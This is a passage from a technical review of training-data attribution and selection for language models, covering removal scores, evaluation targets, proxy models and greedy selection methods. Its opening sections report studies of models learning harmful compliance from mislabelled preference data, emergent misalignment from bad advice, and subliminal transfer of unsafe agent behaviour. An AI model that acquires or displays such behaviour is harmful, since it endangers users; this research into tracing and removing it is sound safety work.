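Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a clear success on a fault that arose naturally. OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this in preference training, which uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. A probe ranked the 378,000 pairs, and many of the highest-ranked were mislabelled, with the harmful response marked as better.

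Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, or 8 percent, reduced harmful responses by 63 percent. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 percent, so here too correcting examples worked better than deleting them. Twenty language models had generated the data, and leaving out data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84 percent, which fits the advice to score whole sources instead of single examples. Scoring with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge, although both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were deleted.

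Deletion is less effective when every example is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and got misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. They retrained 12 times for each deletion, which makes this one of the more reliable trials. Deleting the most influential 20 percent of examples lowered the rate to 40 percent, deleting a random 20 percent barely changed it, and deleting the least influential 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. The scores therefore ranked the examples usefully, but deleting the most influential ones still left the model badly misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of the data produced as much misalignment as training on the full set, so a developer would have to delete nearly everything to remove the behaviour.

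In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that a simple activation score rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The original increase was small, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

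Choosing what to delete is hardest when the text shows no sign of the behaviour. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up traits that the output doesn't visibly contain. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that deleting single tokens worked much better than deleting whole examples, but that choosing them with EK-FAC worked slightly less well than using a simpler method.

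*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) effectively includes a leave-one-out test. A language model checked 1,200 filtered records of an unsafe agent's actions and found one more to remove. The agent retrained without that record had an average unsafe behaviour rate of 41.8 percent over three seeds, compared with 35.5 percent for the agent trained with it. With one seed, the rate rose from 8.8 to 27.8 percent. The record showed a destructive action, so removing it probably did not cause the increase. Behaviour rates can evidently vary between runs by far more than the effects most of these trials are designed to detect.

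### Unlearning parts of a pretraining corpus

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which parts of OLMo 3's pretraining corpus support social reasoning. Retraining a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch for each deletion would take far too much compute, so they used unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. Social reasoning is a useful ability, but the same approach could trace an unwanted one.

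They sampled 5.68 million documents and scored them with TrackStar against four benchmarks. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format. The averages for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, were very different from those for the other three benchmarks, which covered science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Literature, social life and customer-support text scored highly for SocialIQA, while technical documentation scored higher for the other three.

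To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model forget the highest-scoring documents in each of 24 topics, and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. On SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents reduced accuracy by a median of 1.6 points more than forgetting random ones. On each of the two knowledge tests, the difference was about 0.2 points and hard to distinguish from zero. On the science reasoning test, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. The check therefore supports the scores on one of the four benchmarks. The project used about 37,000 hours of processor time.

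Unlearning also differs from deletion. It pushes the model away from a text, which can damage an ability the model would have learned from other documents if the text had never been there. The 1.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of deleting those documents before training.

Deleting text before training can have a lasting effect when the aim is to remove a body of knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models pretrained on a corpus filtered to remove material on biological risks. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, these models did noticeably worse on a test of that knowledge than a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. Specialist facts probably appear in few documents besides those removed, whereas a model can pick up an assistant's manner from almost any conversation.

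## How the choice of evaluation set and scoring model changes the scores

A developer who wants to remove one behaviour can use examples of that behaviour as the evaluation set. A general-purpose model has no obvious evaluation set, because people use it for recipes, contracts and code, and a training text that improves its predictions of one may worsen its predictions of another.

### One text, two evaluation sets

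Suppose a developer wants a model that predicts both recipes and court judgments, and measures every removal score on a separate evaluation set for each. Write w for the weight the developer gives to recipes. The combined loss is a weighted average of the two losses, so the combined score is the same weighted average of the two scores:

v = w × v(recipes) + (1 − w) × v(judgments)

Here are the scores, in nats, of a lentil recipe and a court report:

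| Weight on recipes | Lentil recipe | Court report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (recipes only) | +0.0040 | −0.0010 |
| 0.9 | +0.0034 | −0.0004 |
| 0.5 | +0.0010 | +0.0020 |
| 0.2 | −0.0008 | +0.0038 |
| 0 (judgments only) | −0.0020 | +0.0050 |

A developer who deletes every text with a negative score will delete the court report if w is above 5/6 and the recipe if w is below 1/3. Both texts stay if w is from 1/3 to 5/6.

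The right value of w depends on what the model is for and how much each kind of mistake matters, so it can't be found by measurement. The developer, or whoever commissions the model, has to choose it. If they don't, the way the loss is averaged sets w by default. For example, if the two evaluation sets go into one file and the recipes have nine times as many tokens as the other set, averaging the loss over tokens sets w to 0.9.

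*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) scored web documents against the pooled words of seven benchmarks. HellaSwag and SWAG supplied most of the words, so they had the most influence on the scores, although the final average counted all seven benchmarks equally.

In the same study, the ranking of three web corpora depended on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion weights on 60 billion tokens from each corpus. On MMLU and the ARC science questions, FineWeb-Edu gave the best model, followed by DCLM and then C4. The order was reversed on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations.

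The choice of target can even determine whether pruning helps. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight model, on 5 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. They ran two trials that differed only in the target, using several selection methods to keep 60 percent of the tokens. The figures are average accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

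| Training text | Target: more of the same web pages | Target: worked mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Random 60% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Selected by RHO-1 | 14.5% | 27.1% |
| Selected by BLADE | 17.5% | 31.3% |

They explain the difference by arguing that training on a whole corpus minimises the average loss on text like that corpus. If the evaluation set is more of the same text, the full corpus already leads to the lowest loss that unlimited training could reach. Pruning can help the model reach that loss sooner, but it can't lower it. Pruning can improve the final loss only if the evaluation set differs from the corpus and some of the corpus is closer to the evaluation set than the rest.

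Before scoring anything, a developer can check for such a difference by training once on the full corpus and comparing how far the loss falls on the corpus and on the target. In this trial, the loss fell from 1.97 to 1.70 on held-out web pages, but only from 1.26 to 1.14 on the worked problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a small difference doesn't prove that the target matches the corpus, because quite different kinds of text can have similar average losses.

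Even with a carefully chosen target, a score can mislead for four reasons. A lower loss may not mean better performance on tasks, a narrow target may leave out other abilities, a small scoring model may respond to text differently from the large one it stands in for, and the evaluation set is a finite sample that developers reuse.

### Loss and task performance

The basic removal score measures loss on held-out text. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) found that pruning can raise this loss and still produce a model that does better on tasks. They used a scoring model with 125 million weights to measure the perplexity of every text in a corpus, then kept half of the texts. The best half to keep was the one with the highest perplexity for the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, and the middle half for Dolma, which is mostly web pages. They then trained models with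 a billion weights on pruned and unpruned data, using the same number of tokens, and tested them on 33 question-answering tasks, with scores rescaled so that guessing gives 0.

| Corpus | Pruning | Perplexity on held-out corpus text | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | None | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| Pile | Kept high perplexity | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma | None | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma | Kept middle perplexity | 14.33 | 15.35 |

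After pruning, held-out loss rose by 0.083 nats on the Pile and 0.057 on Dolma. These increases are large for removal scores, and anyone judging the deletions by held-out loss would have restored the deleted text. The increases are unsurprising, because the held-out text still contained the kinds of text that pruning had removed from training.

The choice of measure also changed a conclusion about scoring models. Marion and colleagues judged perplexity pruning by held-out perplexity and found no apparent benefit from a small scoring model. Ankner and colleagues used task scores instead, and found that pruning with a small model raised the average score of a model with 3 billion weights by 2.0 points with training data from the Pile and 0.6 with data from Dolma. Here too, one score fell although the average rose. With the Pile, the larger model's score for symbolic problem solving dropped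 from 4.9 to 2.9.

The comparison changed both the measure, from loss to accuracy, and the evaluation data, from corpus text to questions, so these results don't show that loss is always a poor measure. Loss may work well if the developer measures it on the right text.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) used small models trained on 25 corpora to predict which corpora would be best for a model with a billion weights. On two coding benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for this, presumably because they solved so few problems. The probability they gave to the correct solutions, which is closely related to the loss on those solutions, predicted the better of two corpora about 80 percent of the time. However, once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the large model's compute, accuracy was usually the better predictor.

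### Narrow targets and general ability

Developers can select training text directly for the tasks they care about. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a relevance score instead of a removal score. Its method, BETR, converts benchmark questions and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. BETR ranks the documents by similarity to each question, then scores each document by its best rank across all the questions. A fast classifier then learns to recognise high-scoring documents, so that it can filter the rest of the corpus.

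They used two groups of benchmarks. Core contains ten common ones, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and Noncore contains 39 others. They trained models with 7 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, each time keeping the top 10 percent of the same web corpus:

| How they chose the text | Core average | Noncore average |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
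| DCLM quality classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Targeting Core gave the best results on Core and the worst on everything else (Noncore), even though Core seems like a broad target that covers general knowledge, common sense and language understanding.

Narrower targets had much larger side effects. In shorter runs, Mizrahi and colleagues selected text for one benchmark at a time. The model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag scored 61.5 percent on HellaSwag but only 28.7 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25. The model trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. Targeting all ten Core benchmarks together gave 59.9 on HellaSwag and 48.9 on MMLU, so the mixed target kept most of the gain on each.

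Kim and colleagues tested the removal score itself in this way. They used the exact unigram formula, with one change: no word's count can fall below one, so removing a word's last occurrence doesn't give an infinite score. They kept the best-scoring 20 percent of two web corpora, trained on 70 billion tokens, and repeated each run with three seeds. With FineWeb-Edu and a model of 3.33 billion weights, the results were:

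| How they chose the text | Seven targeted benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.8% | 44.9% |
| DSIR, a relevance score with the same target | 62.8% | 43.4% |
| Unigram removal score | 64.6% | 45.6% |

The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, so the 1.8-point gain on the targeted benchmarks is almost certainly real. The 0.7-point gain on the others is less certain. In tests on DCLM with a smaller model, accuracy on the targeted benchmarks rose with each reduction in the share of the corpus kept, while accuracy on the others showed no trend.

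This is a good result for a method that Klakow proposed for speech recognition in 2000. It also suggests that selecting for a target doesn't always damage other abilities. But the four other benchmarks were not very different from the targets. Their word frequencies overlapped with those of the targets by about 60 percent, nearly as much as one targeted benchmark overlapped with the remaining six.

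The mathematics trial had a similar limit. When BLADE selected text that resembled worked problems, accuracy rose from 4.3 to 21.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only from 20.4 to 20.8 percent on the science and technology questions of MMLU. Almost all of the average gain came from tasks that resembled the target.

A narrow target may harm small models more than large ones. *Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (2026) describes a method that uses small sets of task examples to steer what the model learns from each text, rather than to choose the texts. A model with half a billion weights improved from 22.2 to 29.6 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, but got worse on MMLU. The MMLU scores of models with 4 and 7 billion weights barely changed.

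### Small scoring models and large final models

Scores from a small proxy model, such as the one in BLISS, are useful only if the final model responds to the text in a similar way.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 57 million and 760 million weights on ten different bodies of text, such as arXiv papers, books and Wikipedia. The larger models took 175 times as much compute. For each of six evaluation sets, they measured how well the small models' losses predicted the large models' losses, as a share of the variation explained:

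| Evaluation set | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| C4 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 0.97 |
| Pile | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | 0.65 |

The relation was often strong even when the small model did no better than guessing on the task. It weakened on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA with an even smaller proxy model of 40 million weights.

These figures are encouraging for choosing between whole sources, but arXiv papers and novels are so different that a proxy could easily rank them correctly and still rank two similar documents incorrectly. A selection trial in the same study is closer to pruning. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies of various sizes to choose training text for a model with 760 million weights, with either LAMBADA or SQuAD as the target. Selected text worked better than random text at every proxy size, and the benefit began to shrink only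 when the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

DataDecide is a harder test because many of its 25 corpora are variants of each other, some differing only in how strictly a classifier filtered them. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion weights, on every corpus. They used the small models to predict which of two corpora would give the higher average score on ten benchmarks at the largest size. Models with 150 million weights, which need about 2 percent of the compute of the largest, were right for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fitting curves to several small sizes and extending them to the largest worked no better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

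Prediction accuracy also depended on the benchmark. Very small runs could predict results on ARC Easy, but almost no run smaller than the full one could predict results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Some errors are unavoidable when predicting from a single small model size, because one corpus can be better for small models and another for large ones.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), a reanalysis of DataDecide, points out that ranking a high share of pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. There are 300 pairs among 25 corpora. If a small run ranks the worst corpus first and puts the other 24 in the right order, it gets only 24 pairs wrong and is 92 percent accurate, while the actual small sizes reached at most 89 percent. Yet a developer who trusted that ranking would train on the worst corpus and lose 7.6 points of accuracy compared with the best. This is a worst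 case, and in the actual data, sizes with higher pairwise accuracy tended to lead to better choices. The same problem applies to pruning, because a developer who deletes the bottom tenth of a corpus depends on the ranking near the cutoff, and an overall correlation mostly reflects the rest of the ranking.

How much text to delete also changes with scale. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of a corpus ranked by BETR. With 10²⁰ operations of training compute, keeping 3 percent worked best. At 10²² it was 10 percent, and their fitted curves put the best share at 30 percent for 10²³. They summarise the trend as

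best percentage to keep ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. The formula reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody should rely on it that far beyond the data, and the trend was much weaker when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. But it suggests that a small proxy will recommend deleting text that a large model could use.

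The scoring model can also be too simple to detect an ability. A unigram model, for example, uses only word frequencies, so it can't detect grammar. Kim and colleagues gave a grammar test to three models with 1.33 billion weights. The model whose training corpus best matched the test in word frequencies scored 61 percent, and the one whose corpus matched worst scored 81 percent.

They also used unigram scores to filter the web text for a model with 30 billion weights. Both the filtered and unfiltered runs started at 71.2 percent on MMLU. The filtered run reached 74.3 percent after a further 200 billion tokens, and the unfiltered run reached 75.6 percent after about 2 trillion. They didn't train on 200 billion unfiltered tokens for comparison, so the benefit of filtering is unknown.

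### A finite evaluation set, used many times

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model's true accuracy on such questions is 50 percent. Its measured accuracy will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good pruning rules and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear about 3 points better than it is. This apparent advantage would disappear on new questions. In practice it is usually smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and so partly share their errors.

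A separate final test stops protecting against this once a developer uses its results to revise the pruning rule, because the test is then part of the selection process. The same thing can happen across a field if researchers keep the methods that do well on the same few benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues note that some selection methods target only one or two evaluation tasks.

Leakage is a more direct problem, because copies of evaluation text in the training data rank at the top. Kim and colleagues searched samples of their corpora for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of the items had a match in any corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, however, 4.9 percent of the items in SciQ, a science quiz, had a match, as did 11.3 percent of those in BoolQ, whose passages may well appear on the web.

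To measure how much leakage had helped, they deleted the matching documents from DCLM, selected text again and retrained a model with 1.34 billion weights. The gain over random text on the targeted benchmarks fell from 4.1 to 3.4 points, so most of it didn't depend on copied text. The 0.7-point drop may reflect leakage or ordinary variation between runs.

For the Core target, Mizrahi and colleagues used only the benchmarks' training questions wherever a separate training set existed. Using the test questions instead gave a Core average of 62.4 rather than 62.3, so seeing the test questions gave no measurable advantage. The Noncore target did include test questions, but this result suggests that they made little difference. Removing documents that overlapped with the tests changed the Core average by only 0.2 points. But searches for matching words can't find rephrased questions, so the team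 didn't try to clean their second corpus, which contains 1.9 trillion tokens of text rewritten by language models.

Benchmark accuracy also varies between training runs, and adding more questions doesn't remove this noise. For some corpora in DataDecide, accuracy on most tasks varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points when a model with a billion weights was retrained on the same text. The difference between two such runs can therefore have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, larger than any gain in the pretraining trials of MATES, Group-MATES, BLISS and OPUS. Those trials reduced the noise by averaging over nine or more tasks, but a developer who scores text by its effect on one task can't do this.

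Magnusson and colleagues found that a benchmark is good for comparing corpora when its results vary little between random seeds or vary a lot between corpora. Once they measured the probability of correct answers instead of accuracy, HellaSwag was useful in their small models for the first reason and SocialIQA for the second.

### Scoring text without an evaluation set

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing a target. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, they score a text by how far it moves the model's weights toward their values at the end of training.

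Write θ for the weights just before a training step and θ* for the final weights. The text's own contribution to the step is the update u(i), equal to minus the learning rate times the gradient of its loss, and u is the sum of these updates over the batch. The score is

c(i) = 2 u(i) · (θ* − θ) − u(i) · u

The first term is large when the text moves the weights toward their final values. The second term corrects for step size, so the scores of all the texts in a batch add up to the decrease in squared distance from the final weights.

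Suppose a model has one weight, which is now 1 and will end at 3. One text raises it by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.1, so the weight moves to 1.1. The first text scores 2 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78, and the second scores 2 × (−0.1) × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.39. The scores add up to 0.39, which equals the drop in the squared distance to the final weight, from 4 to 3.61.

Calculating exact scores requires the weights at every training step, so Nishida and colleagues approximated the scores from saved checkpoints. They used 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. In a check on the smallest model, the rank correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late in training. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, which Pythia's developers did not use.

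In the 1.4-billion-weight model, books and literature were relatively prominent among the high-scoring texts early in training, and science and computing became more prominent later. The share of texts that pushed the weights away from their final values rose from at most about 1 percent in the first half of training to 8 to 10 percent near the end. Results for models of other sizes also changed during training, but not always in the same direction. In the two smallest models, science and technology texts became more common among the lowest scores late in training.

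For comparison, the same texts were scored by how well their gradients matched those of held-out text on a chosen subject, and the results depended heavily on the subject. When the held-out text was about science, science texts dominated the top scores early in training. When it was about literature or hobbies, science and technology texts were unusually common among the lowest scores. This is direct evidence that the ranking depends on the evaluation set, which explains the appeal of a score that doesn't need one.

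An obvious objection is that the final weights of one run are themselves a target. Nishida and colleagues tested this by replacing the final weights, from step 143,000, with weights from earlier in the same run:

| Step that supplied the reference weights | Rank correlation with the original scores | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% |
| 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% |
| 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% |
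| 140,000 | 1.00 | 97% |

The ranking clearly depends on the reference point, but the test probably exaggerates how much. It averaged over five stretches of training, four of which came after step 30,000. In those four, a text that moves the model forward usually moves it away from where it was at step 30,000, so the setup almost guarantees a negative correlation. The near-perfect agreement at step 140,000 is weak reassurance because the weights had little time left to change.

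A more basic problem for pruning is that the score treats the final weights as the goal, and those weights come from training on the whole corpus, including any text that should have been deleted. If a tenth of the corpus is spam, the final model has learned to predict spam, and texts that teach it to do so can get high scores. Any other weights count as further from the goal, even if they belong to a better model, so the score cannot measure whether pruning has achieved its purpose of producing a better model than the full corpus does.

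Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of learning, because two networks can make identical predictions with different weights. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this and present the score as a way to study how training proceeds. They didn't train a model on text selected with the score, so its value for choosing data is untested.

### The case for an explicit target

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every method of selecting data has a target, whether or not anyone states it. The DCLM quality classifier, for example, selects text that resembles posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, or a collection of instructions with answers. Its developers chose those examples by comparing benchmark results for various candidates. The benchmarks therefore influenced which text the classifier selects, but someone who has only the classifier can't tell which benchmarks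 mattered or how much.

Listing the targets and weights explicitly makes them easier to criticise. A reader can see, for example, that a developer gave recipes nine times the weight of judgments. The developer can also change the weights without repeating the measurements, as long as the scores for each target are kept separate. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) makes a related criticism of general quality filters, which ignore the abilities a developer wants the model to have.

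Choosing a target explicitly doesn't have to make the model worse. With Noncore as its target, BETR matched the DCLM classifier on both groups of benchmarks, although only 32 percent of their top-ranked documents were the same. Since different selections of general text can work equally well, agreement with an established quality filter is a poor test of a new score.

An explicit target gives no weight to anything its designers forgot to include. Using a wider range of benchmarks helps. When Mizrahi and colleagues built up the Noncore target one benchmark at a time, performance on Core hardly changed over the first five, then improved steadily as they added the rest. But their experiments used only English text and excluded code. A developer who pruned a corpus with their targets could easily delete text that a multilingual model needs, and would not see the loss on any benchmark in either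 target.

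## Choosing which text to add

Removal scores cover only text already in the corpus, so they can't be used to detect that a corpus has no Finnish, for example. New text has to come from outside the corpus, and the pool of candidates has no fixed limits. It may include uncrawled web pages, books that a publisher would sell, and text that nobody has written yet.

A removal score is a poor guide to the value of adding new text, even when the new text closely resembles the old. In the unigram example, the ten-word sentence with three useful words had a removal score of +0.0033 nats. Adding a second copy would lower the loss by only 0.0010 nats, and adding a third would raise it by 0.0006, because each extra copy of a useful word helps less than the one before.

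Low scores can mislead too, since a useful text scores near zero when other texts contain the same information. A developer with 500 lentil recipes might take their low scores to mean that recipes are useless, and reject a recipe for a dish that the corpus lacks.

A candidate's value also depends on what else the developer adds. A good recipe for a dish missing from the training data is worth much less once the developer adds another recipe for that dish, so a ranking made before the first addition soon goes out of date.

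### Cynical selection

Axelrod's method, called cynical selection, updates its scores as it adds sentences. It uses the word frequencies of the target text and of the text the developer already has, a pool of candidate sentences, and optionally a seed, which is text the developer has already chosen. Suppose the chosen text has W words so far, and the word w occurs C(w) times in it. A candidate sentence has n words, including c(w) copies of w, and p(w) is again the word's share of the target text. Adding the sentence changes a unigram model's loss on the target by

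ln[(W + n)/W] − Σ p(w) ln[(C(w) + c(w))/C(w)]

These are the two terms of the removal score with their signs reversed. The first is a penalty for length, which favours short sentences. The second is a gain that favours long sentences with many words that are common in the target text but rare in the chosen text. A negative total means that adding the sentence improves the model.

Suppose the seed has 100 words, and "butter", "oven" and "salt" each occur once. In the target text, "butter" makes up 10 percent of the words, "oven" 9 percent and "salt" 2 percent. The pool has three five-word sentences, and apart from these three words, none of the words in them occur in the target.

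| Sentence | Useful words | Change in loss, first pick | Change in loss, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | butter, salt | −0.0344 | already chosen |
| B | butter | −0.0205 | +0.0060 |
| C | oven | −0.0136 | −0.0159 |

For the first pick, every sentence has a penalty of ln(105/100) = 0.0488. Sentence A has the largest gain, (0.10 + 0.02) × ln 2 = 0.0832, so the program picks it. The chosen text now has 105 words and two copies of "butter". Sentence B, which ranked second, would add a third copy for a gain of only 0.10 × ln(3/2) = 0.0405. This is less than the new penalty of 0.0465, so adding B would make the model worse. The program picks C instead, and the two picks together lower the loss by 0.0503. Picking A and B, the top two in the first ranking, would have lowered it by 0.0284.

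After the second pick, adding B would still raise the loss by 0.0039, so the program stops. Axelrod presents this stopping rule as an advantage over the cross-entropy difference, which requires the developer to train models on selections of several sizes to find the best size.

The example shows that the method doesn't quite have diminishing returns, although Axelrod suggests it does. The value of adding sentence C rose from 0.0136 to 0.0159 nats after A was added, because the length penalty shrinks as the chosen text grows. The gain term has diminishing returns but the total doesn't, so the usual guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply.

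A word missing from the chosen text has a count of zero, which makes the gain from adding it infinite. The program therefore starts by collecting sentences that contain missing words. Axelrod reports that its selections leave about 80 percent fewer unknown words than selections made by cross-entropy difference, but the paper includes no tests of trained models.

### Making the search affordable

The simplest search rescores every remaining sentence after each pick, so ranking a pool of a million sentences takes about 5 × 10¹¹ scores. Axelrod says the computation grows as N³ log N for N sentences, but rescoring and sorting the pool once per pick takes on the order of N² log N steps, which is still too many for a large pool.

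Axelrod's main shortcut is to first find the word that would help most if the next sentence added one copy of it, and then score only the sentences that contain that word. In a pool of N sentences, a typical word occurs in roughly the cube root of N, or about a hundred sentences in a pool of a million, so the whole search takes about 10⁸ scores. The program also merges most of the vocabulary into a few classes, keeping separate counts only for the 10,000 or so words that are much more common in the target than in the existing text. Axelrod estimates that the amount of computation now grows as N^(4/3) log N.

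A sentence's gain can only shrink as the chosen text grows, so the program can save further work by not rescoring every sentence. It rescores the sentence at the top of its list, finds that sentence's new position, and then rescores only the sentences above that position.

For large jobs, a batch mode picks several sentences before updating the scores, which reduces the growth to N log N. Because the scores don't change within a batch, identical sentences tend to be picked together. The program removes exact copies from each batch, but it can still add differently worded sentences that contain the same useful words.

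These shortcuts can miss the best sentence. A sentence with several fairly useful words may be better than any sentence containing the single most useful word, but the program would skip it for the time being.

### Interactions in neural networks

Heo and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks, using influence functions instead of word counts. For each text i, let u(i) = H⁻¹∇ℓ. Removing the text shifts the model's weights by about u(i)/N, and adding another like it shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Write u(S) for the sum of these vectors over a group S. The estimated change in the evaluation loss from adding the group is

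−(1/N) ∇f · u(S) + (1/2N²) u(S) · H_f u(S)

where H_f is the curvature of the evaluation loss. The first term is the ordinary influence estimate with its sign reversed, and it simply adds up the effects of the texts. The second contains a term u(i) · H_f u(j) for every pair. This is usually positive when two texts push the model in similar directions, so it reduces the estimated benefit of adding both.

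In the earlier one-weight example, N was 1,000, ∇f was 0.5 and u was 0.8/4 = 0.2. Suppose H_f is 4. Adding one text lowers the estimated loss by 0.0001, and the correction is less than a thousandth of that. When identical texts are added, the first term grows in proportion to their number, but the correction grows with the square of that number. For 500 texts, the first term is −0.05 and the correction is +0.02, so the estimated loss falls by 0.03. For 1,000, they are −0.10 and +0.08, so it falls by only 0.02.

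To choose texts one at a time, the program picks the candidate with the lowest value of

−(1/N) ∇f · u(i) + (1/N²) u(S) · H_f u(i) + (1/2N²) u(i) · H_f u(i)

where S is now the set of texts already chosen. The middle term penalises candidates that resemble those texts, and the program updates it after every pick. It keeps a running total of H_f u(S), so each update takes only one dot product per candidate. Unlike Axelrod's counts, the gradients stay fixed throughout, so the estimate may become less accurate as the selection grows.

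Similar texts aren't always redundant. Heo and colleagues show that in a classifier, two similar examples are partly redundant if they have the same label, but if their labels differ, each makes the other more useful, because together they help locate the boundary between the labels.

They checked the estimate by retraining six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. They removed groups of similar examples, usually 400 per group, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with the actual changes in all six cases, exceeding the ordinary influence estimate by as much as 0.67. Adding up separate effects is least accurate for groups of similar examples, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random groups.

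In a larger trial, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples, selected separately for each of seven tasks. Two of the methods they compared, RDS+ and NV-Embed, choose examples whose internal representations resemble those of the target task. The scores below are averages over five seeds.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA (algebra) | SQuAD | Average of seven tasks | Processor hours |
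|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 63.0 | none |
| Ordinary influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 315 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 23 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 109 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 79.9 | 66.8 | 31 |

The corrected method beat random selection on all seven tasks and had the best score on five. Ordinary influence used the same gradients and differed only in leaving out interactions between texts, but it did worse than random on six. This is strong evidence that overlap between texts was a major reason ordinary influence selection did poorly here. The greedy step took about 50 seconds per task, so the correction added almost no computing time.

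However, none of these experiments added text to an existing training set. The retraining check removed groups, and the Llama trial trained the final model only on the selected examples. The formula assumes that new examples are added to the old ones, and it could be more accurate or less accurate in that case than in these experiments.

### Reversing training and validation

These influence methods need a gradient for every candidate. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026) presents a method that needs less compute, for developers who have only a small sample of the target text. It trains the model briefly on that sample and measures how the model's loss on each candidate changes, which reverses the usual roles of the two sets.

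This works because the effect of a small training step is nearly symmetric. If the model takes a step on candidate x with learning rate η, its loss on target example z falls by about

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(x)

Training on a candidate changes the loss on the target by about as much as training on the target changes the loss on the candidate. With gradients of 0.5 and 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, either loss falls by about 0.004. The change in a candidate's loss after training on the target therefore estimates how much the candidate would help with the target. This symmetry holds only for small steps, so Jain and colleagues train on the target at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

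In the experiments, the target sample had 1,024 examples and the program scored 32,768 candidates. It first trained a model on 4,096 other examples chosen at random from the pool. After each pass, it trained a copy of the model on the target sample and compared the two models' losses on every candidate. This took two loss calculations per candidate per pass. Testing the candidates directly would have taken a separate training step for each one, then more than 33 million loss calculations in all.

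Jain and colleagues tested the method in five instruction-tuning set-ups with Llama-3-8B, averaging ten runs of each. It generally gave a lower test loss than random selection, and it beat LESS in four of the five. Sometimes it helped as much as doubling the number of randomly chosen examples. Scoring took about two hours, and LESS took four. The method also beat random selection in a second task, recognising people's names, while LESS did not.

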